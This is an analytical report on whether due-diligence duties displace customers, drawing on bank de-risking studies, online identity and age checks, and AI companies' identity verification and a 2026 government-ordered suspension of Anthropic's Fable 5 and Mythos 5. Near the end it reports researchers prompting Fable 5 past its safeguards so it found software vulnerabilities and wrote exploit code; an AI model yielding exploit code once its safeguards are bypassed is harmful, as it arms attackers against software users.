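The World Bank collected figures from several smaller markets in its eight-country study, but left most of the countries unnamed because their governments wanted confidentiality. In one country, industry records listed 158 accounts that foreign banks had closed, 105 of which belonged to remittance companies and their partners. In another, the share of foreign-exchange traders with a foreign-currency account at a local bank fell from 80 per cent at the end of 2014 to 51 per cent by 2017. One bank closed 42 of its 56 traders' accounts to keep its own correspondent banks. Elsewhere, a bank froze six accounts of a global money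 transfer firm for three days and then closed them. The firm then got its $50 million back, but the families expecting the money had to wait much longer.

It is harder to show that families received less over time. Remittances fell over five years in four of the eight countries and rose in the other four. The largest fall was 79 per cent, between 2012 and 2016. But remittances kept rising in one country where some European banks had told local banks not to use their accounts for them. The cost of sending money also rose in some places and fell in others. It went from 8.1 to 10.1 per cent in a year along the main route to one country, and from 5.3 to 4.3 per cent in another country that had suffered severe de-risking. The World Bank's researchers concluded that they could not separate the effect of closures from other influences, such as oil prices and the number of firms competing on a route.

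### Charities

Charities rarely came up in the eight countries. One local bank's correspondent had ordered it to stop serving non-governmental organisations, and some other local banks had noticed that their correspondents considered charities risky.

The evidence from charities is stronger. The World Bank cites a random-sample survey of American non-profits that work abroad, in which two thirds reported trouble with banks. The most common complaints were delayed transfers (37 per cent), higher fees (33 per cent) and excessive requests for documents (26 per cent). The random sample matters because much of the other evidence on de-risking comes from organisations that came forward with a complaint. But most of these charities still had a bank, and they suffered more from delays and added expense than from outright refusal.

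A charity can also lose access when a bank closes somebody else's account, even if no bank has judged the charity itself to be risky. Relief agencies in conflict zones often depend on local currency dealers to turn dollars into money they can spend on food and wages. Correspondent banks tend to treat these dealers as money transfer firms, and local banks have closed the dealers' accounts. An agency may then have to deliver aid in a foreign currency, at a rate about 3 percentage points worse.

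### Banks that lost their correspondents

The best count of correspondent relationships comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. The count uses records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. According to CPMI's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021), the number of relationships fell by about 25 per cent between 2011 and 2020, while the number and value of payments grew.

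The annual series ended with the figures for 2022, when the CPMI completed the work it had promised the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. Officials still use these figures. In his October 2025 speech *Cross-border payments*, Smets (2025) showed that the number of correspondents had fallen in every region between 2011 and 2022, although payment volumes had trended upwards.

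Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) explain in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* that banks are counted separately in each corridor, a one-way route between two countries. A bank active in five corridors counts five times, and if it leaves the two quietest, the count drops by two, though hardly any customers may notice. A fall of a quarter in the count therefore does not mean that a quarter of banks lost the ability to pay abroad.

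On its country visits, the World Bank found that the same trend affected individual banks differently. In one country, local banks lost 35 correspondent relationships between December 2015 and January 2017 and gained 10. In the country with 158 closed accounts, banks set up 52 new relationships. One bank lost 25 correspondent accounts and opened 27 others. Another bank approached 42 possible correspondents in the United States, Canada and Europe, and after six months only one had agreed. A prominent bank in the same country had no correspondent for four months, could not meet some of its obligations and had to stop offering credit card services in foreign currencies.

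Replacement correspondents could be expensive. One bank's cost per transaction rose from $9 to between $50 and $60 when it changed correspondents. Most banks absorbed such increases, but some customers paid. After one building society switched from a British correspondent to an American one, its customers, mostly pensioners who had once worked in Britain, had to pay $40 for each transfer of their pension.

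The World Bank judged the effect on whole economies to be limited across the eight countries. Banks coped with fewer correspondents or found new ones, and no country considered the disruption to trade finance a significant problem, though two banks in one country said they had lost 10 per cent or more of that business. The finding carries some weight because the researchers chose seven of the countries partly out of concern about de-risking there, so the sample should lean towards bad cases. But the choice also depended on which governments were willing to take part, the countries measured the effects in different ways, and there was no comparison group of similar countries that had kept their correspondents. This method could not have detected whether an economy would have grown faster without the closures.

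Small island states are the main exception. The World Bank called the impact there acute, and the problem has continued since its study. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* describes the number of correspondents serving Pacific banks as "unsustainably low" and a risk to the region's financial system. The Forum is campaigning to improve these links, so it has reason to stress the danger, but its warning is plausible. A small island generates few payments, so a correspondent earns little there, and if the last one leaves, no other local bank has a connection to share.

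### Business that moved to another regulated firm

The switch to new correspondents was itself a mild form of displacement, since the payments moved from one regulated bank to another. Customers of remittance firms made similar moves. The World Bank found that as account closures forced small firms out of one market, some of their business went to larger licensed firms, which generally charged more.

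The most careful study of such a shift is *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026), which examines banks in the United States after the authorities stepped up money-laundering enforcement in late 2012, around the time of the HSBC settlement. Because the change applied nationwide, the study focused on counties where it would affect banks more, those that the White House had designated as centres of drug trafficking. These made up about 17 per cent of all counties in 2012. The study compared how branches and deposits changed in those counties and in others between 2010 and 2016, a method known as difference-in-differences. This method relies on the two groups having followed similar paths beforehand, and branches and deposits had been growing at similar rates in both.

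After 2012, small banks cut their branches and deposits in the drug-trafficking counties relative to other counties, and large banks expanded theirs. The total number of branches did not change significantly. Total deposits rose relative to other counties, so there was no general flight from banks. Ağca and colleagues attribute the shift to the cost of compliance, much of which banks must pay regardless of size. They cite an industry survey in which compliance costs were 0.83 per cent of assets for small banks and 0.08 per cent for large ones.

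Borrowers seem to have done well. Large banks made 14 per cent more small-business loans of the kind reported under a federal community-lending law, and total lending under the main small-business programmes showed no significant relative change. The number of small businesses in these counties grew. These results are a counterexample to the idea that tougher duties must shut local people out, but they describe ordinary depositors and borrowers. A remittance firm losing its account would barely change such totals.

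The study also can't show what happened to drug money. Deposits in a county come overwhelmingly from households and legal businesses, so a trafficker could take his cash elsewhere without visibly changing the total. Banks seem to have kept noticing suspicious customers, since the drug-trafficking counties produced 74 per cent of the country's suspicious activity reports in 2012 and between 78 and 80 per cent in each of the next three years. But banks may have been filing more reports to protect themselves, as some told American auditors they did.

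Business can become less visible even when it stays with a regulated firm. The World Bank found local banks replacing global correspondents with second- or third-tier ones. Some had turned to a bank that had recently been ordered out of the United States for breaking money-laundering rules. An Australian money transfer firm that lost its account began using a cash-handling company, which collected money from the firm's outlets, paid it into its own account and wired it on. The fee for a transfer rose from 6 to 8 Australian dollars. The money still passed through a bank, but the bank's customer was now the cash handler, one step further from the people sending the money.

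### Payments to countries on a watch list

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, came closest to testing whether pressure on banks diverts international payments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, often called the grey list. Banks take a listing as a warning that regulators will expect more checks on business with that country. FATF updates the list on a regular schedule, three times a year, so a country's listing rarely coincides exactly with other problems there.

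Collin and colleagues used monthly counts of customers' cross-border SWIFT payments from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared payments before and after each listing with payments elsewhere, allowing for each country's long-term trend. A listed country received about 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world, though the drop often took a year or more to appear. The number of payments listed countries sent did not change consistently. They called this a puzzle, because a country losing its correspondent banks should have trouble both sending and receiving payments.

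Longer routes cannot easily explain the drop. When a payment passes through an intermediary, SWIFT usually records a message for each leg. A payment from New York to Nairobi that now goes through London still arrives in Nairobi as one message, so the count of payments received should not fall. The missing payments might have stopped or gone outside the banking system, or banks might have rightly refused them. The researchers had the number of payments but not their value, so senders might also have combined several small payments into one large one.

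Collin and colleagues also tested for rerouting directly. If banks in listed countries had started sending payments to the United States or other FATF members through third countries, those third countries should have passed on more payments for each one they received from the listed group as the list grew. At first, the results fit this pattern. With each country added to the list, the number of payments passed on to FATF members rose by about 0.06 for every payment received. But the pattern disappeared when the test allowed for countries' own trends, and there was no robust sign of rerouting in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence against rerouting, because the researchers could not trace payments beyond a single leg of their journey.

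Payments from the United States and other FATF members held up, contrary to the expectation that the strictest countries would cut back most. The decline was concentrated among countries with weaker controls, possibly because their banks lacked a cheap way to check customers and so refused more of them. Countries whose large banks had branches in the United States did cut back, so American pressure may still have played a part. But the payments that remained in the banking system shifted partly towards countries better able to vet them, the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

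### Drug money in Colombia

Colombia provides evidence on how criminals respond to checks, which studies of ordinary payments cannot show. In July 2008 its financial regulator ordered banks to build systems for knowing their customers and detecting laundered money, and by early 2010 the order had begun to take effect. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) found that deposits then declined in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking.

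Slutzky and colleagues measured each municipality's exposure to trafficking by the amount of cocaine the authorities had seized there before the rules. In a 2020 draft, they estimated that a municipality one standard deviation more exposed had deposit growth 1.2 percentage points lower after enforcement began, or about an eighth of the earlier average of about 9.5 per cent a year. The decline started roughly 18 months after the regulator issued the order, just as the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors jumped.

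Slutzky and colleagues concluded that less dirty money was entering Colombian banks overall, and that the missing deposits had not just moved to banks in quieter towns. Launderers usually put cash into a bank and then move it between countries to hide its origin, so if the same amount of dirty money had still been entering banks somewhere in Colombia, the amount reaching offshore havens should not have fallen. But Colombian residents' claims on banks in Switzerland, Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man fell by about 37 per cent relative to their claims in lower-risk places.

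This is the best evidence in the banking record that a duty can remove criminal business without most of it reappearing at another bank, but it has two weaknesses. Other governments were pressing Switzerland and the Channel Islands over bank secrecy in the same years, which could have driven away clients of every nationality. The test also covers only banks, so it would miss cash stored in a warehouse or money moved into another trade.

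The researchers raise the second possibility in a footnote to the draft. The number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors fell sharply in 2011, and they suggest that launderers may have turned to illegal gold mining. Colombia's comptroller reported that 63 per cent of the mining sector was operating illegally as of 2011, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier. Displacement into gold is a reasonable guess, but a ten-year comparison cannot show what changed after 2010, and the price of gold rose severalfold over that decade, which would have attracted illegal miners anyway.

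In the same study, banks that had relied on deposits from trafficking areas cut their lending in other places. Sales at small firms that borrowed from the more affected banks fell about 9 per cent further for each standard deviation of exposure. To test whether business in those places had shrunk or only moved off the books, the researchers used satellite measurements of artificial light at night, which register activity whether or not a firm pays tax. The lights dimmed, so business had shrunk. This test doesn't show where the drug money went, because it covers legal firms in towns with little or no trafficking. Those firms lost credit although no bank had judged them risky.

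### Cash, couriers and hawala

Official bodies often warn that payments could move to informal channels. The Financial Stability Board (2018) said the loss of correspondent banks could "drive payments underground", and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures warned in 2021 that it could push payments into less regulated areas. Both warnings accompanied figures from SWIFT, which doesn't record underground payments, so they describe a risk and don't measure how many payments moved.

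The World Bank heard that some small remittance firms without bank accounts moved customers' money through personal accounts or paid commercial couriers to carry cash between countries. Authorities in one of the eight countries said that many customers had left for unregulated channels, especially hawala. In this system, a migrant gives cash to a dealer abroad, and the dealer's partner in the home country pays the family the same amount in local currency. The two dealers settle later, perhaps through goods or a payment in the other direction, so no money has to cross the border for the family to be paid.

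The World Bank described the evidence of a shift to informal channels as circumstantial. Hawala predates the account closures and handles at least as much remittance money as banks do. It is also cheaper and faster and requires fewer documents, so a customer might have chosen it even if the licensed firm had kept its bank account. Some of the shift was therefore probably avoidance rather than a result of closed accounts.

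The survey of American charities comes closest to measuring informal transfers, and 42 per cent reported that they had carried cash. These are legitimate organisations using a method that authorities find hard to trace, so exclusion and displacement occur together. But there is no earlier figure for comparison, and an aid worker in a town without a working bank would carry cash even if the charity's bank at home was helpful.

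Better numbers are scarce because hawala dealers who operate illegally have good reason not to answer surveys, and governments estimate remittances largely from what banks and licensed firms report. In those estimates, a transfer that moves to hawala looks the same as one that was never made. Suppose a firm that handled 100 transfers a month closes. Afterwards, 60 go through another licensed firm, 25 go through hawala and 15 stop. The official total falls by 40. Assuming that all 40 went to hawala would overstate the displacement by 60%, and official records alone would show none of it.

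Studies of bank data therefore tend to miss informal displacement, so their finding none is weak evidence that none happened. Testimony probably overstates it, because researchers visit countries where people have complained, and banks, remittance firms and charities all have an interest in warning that closures help criminals. The two errors may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large either is.

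Trade data offer some indirect evidence. Some criminals move value across borders by misstating the price of traded goods instead of using bank transfers. If stricter banking rules had pushed many of them towards this method, trade in the goods best suited to it should have grown. *No Country for Dirty Money*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, used the staggered timing of FATF's country evaluations and found that stronger rules reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4 per cent, mainly in those goods. Detected laundering cases rose by 37 per cent, but the paper found no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking.

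If trafficking continues at the same level, people must still pay for it, through banks that fail to notice or by other means. Maryland Today reported that a review co-led by the criminologist Peter Reuter found no evidence that laundering has declined since the international anti-laundering system began in 1989. This is consistent with large sums moving outside banks, but also with banks continuing to launder the money, as HSBC did during its probation.

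### How far banking bears out premises two to four

The second premise, that many refused customers are legitimate, is the best supported. Migrants' families, pensioners and relief agencies all lost service or paid more for it because of decisions about a whole category or country. Some closures were deserved, and no study has measured what share of the dropped customers were honest. But the premise requires only that many were, which would be false only if crime were improbably common among charities and remittance customers.

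The third premise requires adequate substitutes, and whether people found them depended largely on how much business they brought. Most banks that lost a correspondent found another. Remittance firms often kept going with arrangements that the World Bank considered unsustainable, and some Pacific banks have few alternatives left. The Colombian deposits suggest that checks can close off a valuable route for criminals, though the launderers may have found another outside banking. The record does not support the strong version of the premise, that everyone who is refused or wants to hide can carry on much as before.

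The fourth premise holds for cash couriers, personal accounts and unlicensed hawala, all of which are harder to watch than a remittance firm's bank account. It does not hold for American deposits that moved from small banks to large ones, or for most correspondent relationships that a bank replaced with another of similar standing. The measured shifts are mostly of the second, less worrying kind, but these are also easier to measure because regulated firms keep records. Measuring how much money went out of sight would require tracking the customers of closed firms from before the closure until well after it. The statistical studies tracked branches, deposits and payment messages instead.

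## What happened when other online services had to check identity

Banks are an imperfect comparison for agent platforms because changing banks is hard. A small bank that loses its correspondent bank may search for months for another, while users of online software can often change providers in minutes. If people move more when moving is easy, the banking record will understate how much displacement a duty on agent platforms would cause. Online services are a closer match, and researchers can often count what users do on them from week to week.

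### Spammers and Chinese domain names

A domain name is a website's address, such as example.com. Each ending, such as .com or China's .cn, has one registry that controls it, and companies called registrars sell the names. For much of 2007 and 2008, the .cn registry, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), offered names for one yuan, or about 12 to 15 American cents, and buyers needed hardly any documents. This appealed to spammers, who need a steady supply of new names because spam messages usually need a working link and mail filters soon block any name that appears in a lot of spam.

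On 14 December 2009 CNNIC began to require formal paperwork to register a .cn domain name. Spamhaus (2009), an organisation that tracks spam, reported that this included company credentials and a stamped seal. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), registration now required a genuine business licence. The lowest price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, measured the response from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. They used three collections of spam, a popular blacklist and the registration records of 1,000 names that spammers had advertised. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering .cn names. They had rarely used Russia's ending, .ru, but they registered a burst of .ru names in mid-December. From mid-January they were registering about as many as they once had under .cn. Their spam kept linking to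 .cn names for about six weeks, probably because they had a stock of cheap ones, and then switched to .ru within a single week in late January.

CNNIC had cleaned up .cn, at some extra cost to spammers, but the total volume of spam did not change. The spammers' move to .ru seems to have lasted, since eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reported that .ru names later made up a third of the distinct domains that one security company found in a month's spam.

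The spam was almost as easy to see under .ru, because a spam link has to be public to attract anyone and the blacklist picked up the new names as it had the old ones. Investigators also lost little useful registration data. CNNIC had just criticised several registrars for inaccurate records. But Spamhaus noted that many networks outside China had started blocking mail with .cn links, a crude defence that would not stop spam linking to .ru.

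The new rules also excluded legitimate users. They limited registrations by individuals, so a student in Beijing who wanted a .cn address for a personal site might no longer be able to get one. Liu and colleagues studied only domain names that appeared in spam, so the number of legitimate users excluded is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the identity requirement mattered, because the price rose at the same time. A spammer who goes through hundreds of domain names might leave over the $10 alone. Much of the fall in registrations came before CNNIC announced the change on 11 December, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers knew about it in advance. The case is good evidence that spammers could move easily, but weaker evidence that they moved to avoid giving their names.

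Liu and colleagues compared this with an American registrar, eNom, that acted on conduct instead of identity. In September 2010 eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies, to find customers running illegal ones. Of the 14,286 .com names in the study that led to pharmacies advertised in spam, 1,223 were registered with eNom. By late January 2011 eNom had suspended 825 of these, or 67 per cent, though LegitScript may not have prompted every suspension. Owners moved another 151 to other registrars, including 100 that went to a single registrar within three days.

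These suspensions took away names that spammers had already paid for, whereas CNNIC had let them use up the names they held. But only 9 per cent of the pharmacy names were registered with eNom, and spammers could register new ones elsewhere. Liu and colleagues concluded that local measures were likely to be ineffective, and that stricter registration rules, such as requiring photo identification, would have to apply worldwide.

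### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites with more than a third pornographic content to verify that visitors are adults. Another 24 states have passed similar laws. Of the two largest sites, Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with such laws, while XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

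Pornhub's blocks are an online example of de-risking, since it refused everyone in whole states instead of checking each visitor. The burden of the checks may not have been its only motive. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suspect that Pornhub also wanted to lead the industry's legal fight against the laws and avoid another scandal.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to study how people reacted to the laws. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what people would have searched for without the laws. In its simplest form, researchers combine several states that have no such law into an artificial "Louisiana", weighted so that its searches closely match the real Louisiana's before the law. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the law. Because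 many states adopted laws at different times, Lang and colleagues mainly used a more general version, which predicts each state's searches from patterns shared across states.

Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 per cent higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6 per cent higher. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a user's connection through a server elsewhere, so websites detect the server's location instead of the user's. Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 800 combinations of dates and methods for each search term. The results pointed in the same direction in at least 98 per cent of them for the two sites, but in only 81 per cent for VPNs.

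Although the percentage changes for the two sites were similar, XVideos gained far fewer searches than Pornhub lost, because Pornhub had started with about three times as many. If there had been 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, Pornhub would have lost 153 and XVideos would have gained 48, about a third of the loss. Lang and colleagues estimate a net fall of roughly this size, though the two sites together make up only about 40 per cent of the market.

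Louisiana provides the best evidence of avoidance, because Pornhub remained open there to any adult who verified their age. The state's system was also unusually private because it told the site only that a visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the average of 34 across all the states studied, and searches for XVideos rose. Many people therefore seem to have left by choice, although some may have been minors, whom the law was meant to exclude. Google's data do not separate minors from adults.

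Search data have other gaps. They include people who search for a site but don't visit it, and miss regular visitors who use a bookmark. Somebody who searches for a VPN may never install one. Google also assigns searches to places by internet address, so if a Texan's VPN connects through California, her searches count as Californian. Part of the measured fall could therefore come from people who kept searching through a VPN. Small sites attract too few searches to track state by state, so it's hard to tell whether users moved to them.

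Brown and colleagues filled several of these gaps with browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners had installed tracking software. The software recorded visits made through a VPN and kept each device assigned to its home area. The researchers compared devices in states that Pornhub had blocked with devices in states where it was still open. For every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the 25 largest sites:

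- 50 hours were already on sites that never complied with the laws;
- 30 hours continued on complying sites, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 hours moved from complying sites to non-complying ones;
- 10 hours stopped.

So only about a fifth of the 50 hours on complying sites disappeared. Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed to them. They followed users for only about two months after each block. Their records leave out private browsing and anyone under 18, and 87 per cent of the devices were computers, although most people view pornography on phones. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and the same might be true of teenagers.

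Critics of the laws had warned that users would move to less regulated and more dangerous sites. Brown and colleagues checked more than 200,000 smaller pornography sites and found no meaningful shift towards them. Almost all the switching was to XVideos and XNXX, which don't check ages but are not hidden, since they were already among the three largest sites. The VPN users did become less visible in one respect, because neither Pornhub nor the state could easily tell where they were.

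### Websites that sell cyberattacks

Subscriptions to attack-for-hire sites start at a few dollars a month and let customers flood a target with internet traffic until it goes offline. Police have tried to close these sites rather than make them identify customers, so the evidence is about how a market reacts when its providers disappear, not about how people react to an identity check.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed this market through two rounds of seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest services, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the seized services came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the authorities seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days.

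Traffic to the services that came back after the first round of seizures stayed 80 to 90 per cent below its old level. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the data source, but recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of that fall, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to new, smaller services. Two large services, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, also survived both rounds. The May seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

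Customers lost some time and convenience. They had to find the service's new address and open new accounts. They often found the address through the operator's chat channel, because a major directory of these services had shut down and search engines listed few of them. About three quarters of the visitors to seized sites tried only one, so many may not have known of another. Some operators added free days to subscriptions to make up for the interruption. Vu and colleagues tracked traffic and attacks, not prices, so it is unclear whether customers paid more.

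Payment companies had put pressure on the market earlier. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, examines leaked records from vDOS, an attack service that earned more than $597,000 in two years. In 2015 researchers posed as buyers to find the PayPal accounts such services used, and PayPal seized the accounts. PYMNTS reported that vDOS's monthly revenue then fell from more than $42,000 to just over $20,000. This suggests that making payment harder deters customers, although some may have gone to a rival. Attack services later moved to cryptocurrency, which PayPal cannot seize.

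The trade became harder to police in other ways. In 2016 the largest hacking forum closed its section for these services, and their advertising scattered across chat channels with no central site. In December 2022, 88 per cent of the seized addresses were registered in the United States, where the FBI could seize them most easily. By May 2023 the share had fallen to 69 per cent, though that round of seizures involved only 13 addresses. The trade remained visible, however, because Vu and colleagues could still read most of the chat channels, and sensors around the world could count attacks wherever the customer had bought them.

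Some activity did disappear for good. Of the services seized in December 2022, 23 never returned, and a few operators advertised their software for sale or looked for freelance work.

### Four conditions that predict displacement

These cases suggest that whether users move elsewhere depends on how easily they can switch, whether an equally good substitute exists, how evenly the rules apply, and how much users value anonymity.

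Switching was easiest for the spammers. A new spam domain is worth little beyond its price, so registering the next one under .ru cost them almost nothing extra. Moving an established name between registrars took more time and effort, and owners moved only 12 per cent of the pharmacy names registered with eNom. Liu and colleagues suspect that spammers had invested most in the names they moved. Switching also took some effort for the attack services' customers, and most did not follow their old provider to its new address.

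People will switch to a substitute only if it does the same job about as well. A .ru link works exactly like a .cn link, and spammers replaced one with the other completely. XVideos is free and looks much like Pornhub, but for every hour that users of complying sites moved to a competitor, they spent three hours on the original sites by getting round the blocks. People who like a particular service may get round a check rather than switch to a similar service, and the service can then no longer trust their location.

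Coverage was uneven in all three markets. CNNIC's rules applied to only one of roughly 270 domain-name endings. The age-verification laws legally covered XVideos, but states had trouble enforcing them against a foreign company, so half of the viewing time was on sites that did not comply. Coverage was more even in Colombia, where the regulator's order applied to banks nationwide, and the deposits missing from drug-trafficking areas did not simply reappear at other banks. If a duty covered every adequate substitute, users who disliked it would have little choice but to comply, evade the check or stop.

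Users' desire for anonymity matters most when a provider would still accept them. In Louisiana, people could have kept using Pornhub by proving their age, but many apparently preferred not to. The attack services' customers were less concerned about hiding, and only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a known VPN or similar service. They had to look elsewhere because the police had closed their provider. A duty that leads providers to refuse users can therefore displace many people who don't much mind being identified, if they can find another provider within minutes.

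## Would AI providers refuse whole groups of customers?

Banks turned away whole groups of customers partly because small accounts did not bring in enough money to cover the checks and the risk. Agent platforms also have many small accounts, and a company would have the same reason to close them if its expected profit, using the bank's formula m − c − pL, were negative. In an example with invented figures, a hobbyist developer pays an AI company $5 a month to run a small coding agent, so m is $60 a year. Checks and monitoring cost $9 (c), and the chance of a penalised failure (p) is 1 in 200,000. If the penalty (L) is $5 million, the expected penalty is $25 and the company makes $26 a year from her account. If L is $20 million, the expected penalty is $100 and the company loses $49.

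If the company can't tell her apart from other hobbyists, it will expect to lose $49 on each of them and will have reason to drop them all. With 200,000 such customers, it would expect about one penalised failure a year. Dropping them would forgo $10.2 million in income after checks to avoid an expected penalty of $20 million, and nearly 200,000 harmless people would lose their accounts. That would satisfy the second premise, that many of those refused are legitimate. The first premise, that providers will refuse whole groups, is harder to judge because AI companies differ from banks in ways that change this calculation.

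### How the sum differs from a bank's

Identity checks cost an AI company relatively little, because software does most of the checking. In its 2024 proposal for cloud providers, the Commerce Department estimated 20 minutes and $39 per check, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting and cloud companies. Even $39 would matter for a customer worth $60. If c were $39 in the hobbyist's first year, the company would lose $4 on her at the lower penalty, though she would become profitable again in her second year if it didn't have to repeat the check.

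An AI company can also do more than a bank to reduce p. A bank sees amounts and payees, while a model's provider can read each request and stop a dangerous one. Suppose better monitoring halves p for the hobbyists. At the higher penalty, the expected penalty falls from $100 to $50. Before the cost of the extra monitoring, each account then makes $1 instead of losing $49, so the hobbyists are profitable if that monitoring costs less than $1 per customer. The company can also block one request, or withhold its most powerful model, without closing the account.

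A young company may also keep an unprofitable customer because she might pay more later, or because it doesn't want a rival to have her. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had planned to end subscribers' included access to its new model, Fable 5, but kept postponing the date after OpenAI released a model of similar ability. The software developer Willison (2026) attributed the postponements to this sort of competition. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, after a May 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion. Closing hundreds of thousands of small accounts would look bad to investors who are paying for growth.

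Finally, nobody knows L, because there is no settled schedule of penalties for failing to check the people who use agents. A company might ignore a penalty it has never seen anyone pay, or fear it more because it can't tell how large it could be. Bankers who found regulators' expectations unclear tended to become more cautious.

### Identity checks that AI companies introduced themselves

Some AI companies began checking identities before any broad American duty required them to, so their choices give some idea of what they would do under one. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced an identity check for organisations that build on its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that passing the check unlocked advanced models and extra features. An organisation needed a government ID from a country OpenAI supported, each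 ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations did not qualify.

The limit now appears stricter. OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that several attempts may lead to blocked access. It requires an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Businesses may have to supply official documents, which OpenAI can check against registration or tax records. It can also decline a business after screening it for risk. OpenAI may occasionally ask ordinary users for ID to show that they are eligible for the service, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions for them.

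Anthropic has begun similar checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request for ID may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a selfie, which usually takes less than five minutes in all. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic does not accept:

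- photocopies, scans or screenshots;
- digital IDs, such as a driving licence on a phone;
- temporary paper IDs;
- student cards, employee badges and other cards that no government issued.

Someone who fails can try again and then ask Anthropic to review the case. Anthropic may still ban someone who passes if they break its rules, are under 18 or created the account in an unsupported location. Banned users can appeal.

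These checks count against the first premise. Two leading companies chose to check individuals, and at least some of the checks apply only to customers who want more powerful features, much as a bank might check riskier customers more closely. But both companies also refuse people by location. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may block or suspend accounts that use its programming interface from anywhere else. Such lists are poor evidence of how companies would respond to a due-diligence duty, because a country may be missing for legal or commercial reasons that have little to do with misuse. They do show that AI companies are willing to refuse everyone in a country.

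Neither company seems to have published figures on how many people fail these checks or leave when asked for ID. The available evidence is complaints on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer working alone says he completed the check without any obvious problem, but OpenAI rejected his identity. In *Unable to verify organization because withpersona won't validate my identity*, support staff told a user that they could not restart or override a failed check. He later found that his organisation had passed anyway, and he never learned why. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun describes being locked out over a mismatch in the language of an ID, with no way to submit a passport instead. A staff member eventually replied that someone was working on the case.

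These complaints can't show how often checks fail, because people seldom write to a forum about a check that went smoothly. But they do show how cheap automation can exclude legitimate customers. A company that spends a few dollars on each check has little money to pay someone to sort out the failures, so a customer with an unusual document may lose access even though nobody decided to refuse people like him.

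### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers because it could not tell which ones the government had excluded. It had released both on 9 June. They were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

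Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. A report of this reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

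The order took effect immediately. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that the danger was minor. Other models it tested, including some of its own weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

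Legally, the order required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access. Anthropic had little reason to expect this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on the basis that using cloud software remotely was not an export. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

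About 100 security specialists also called on the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

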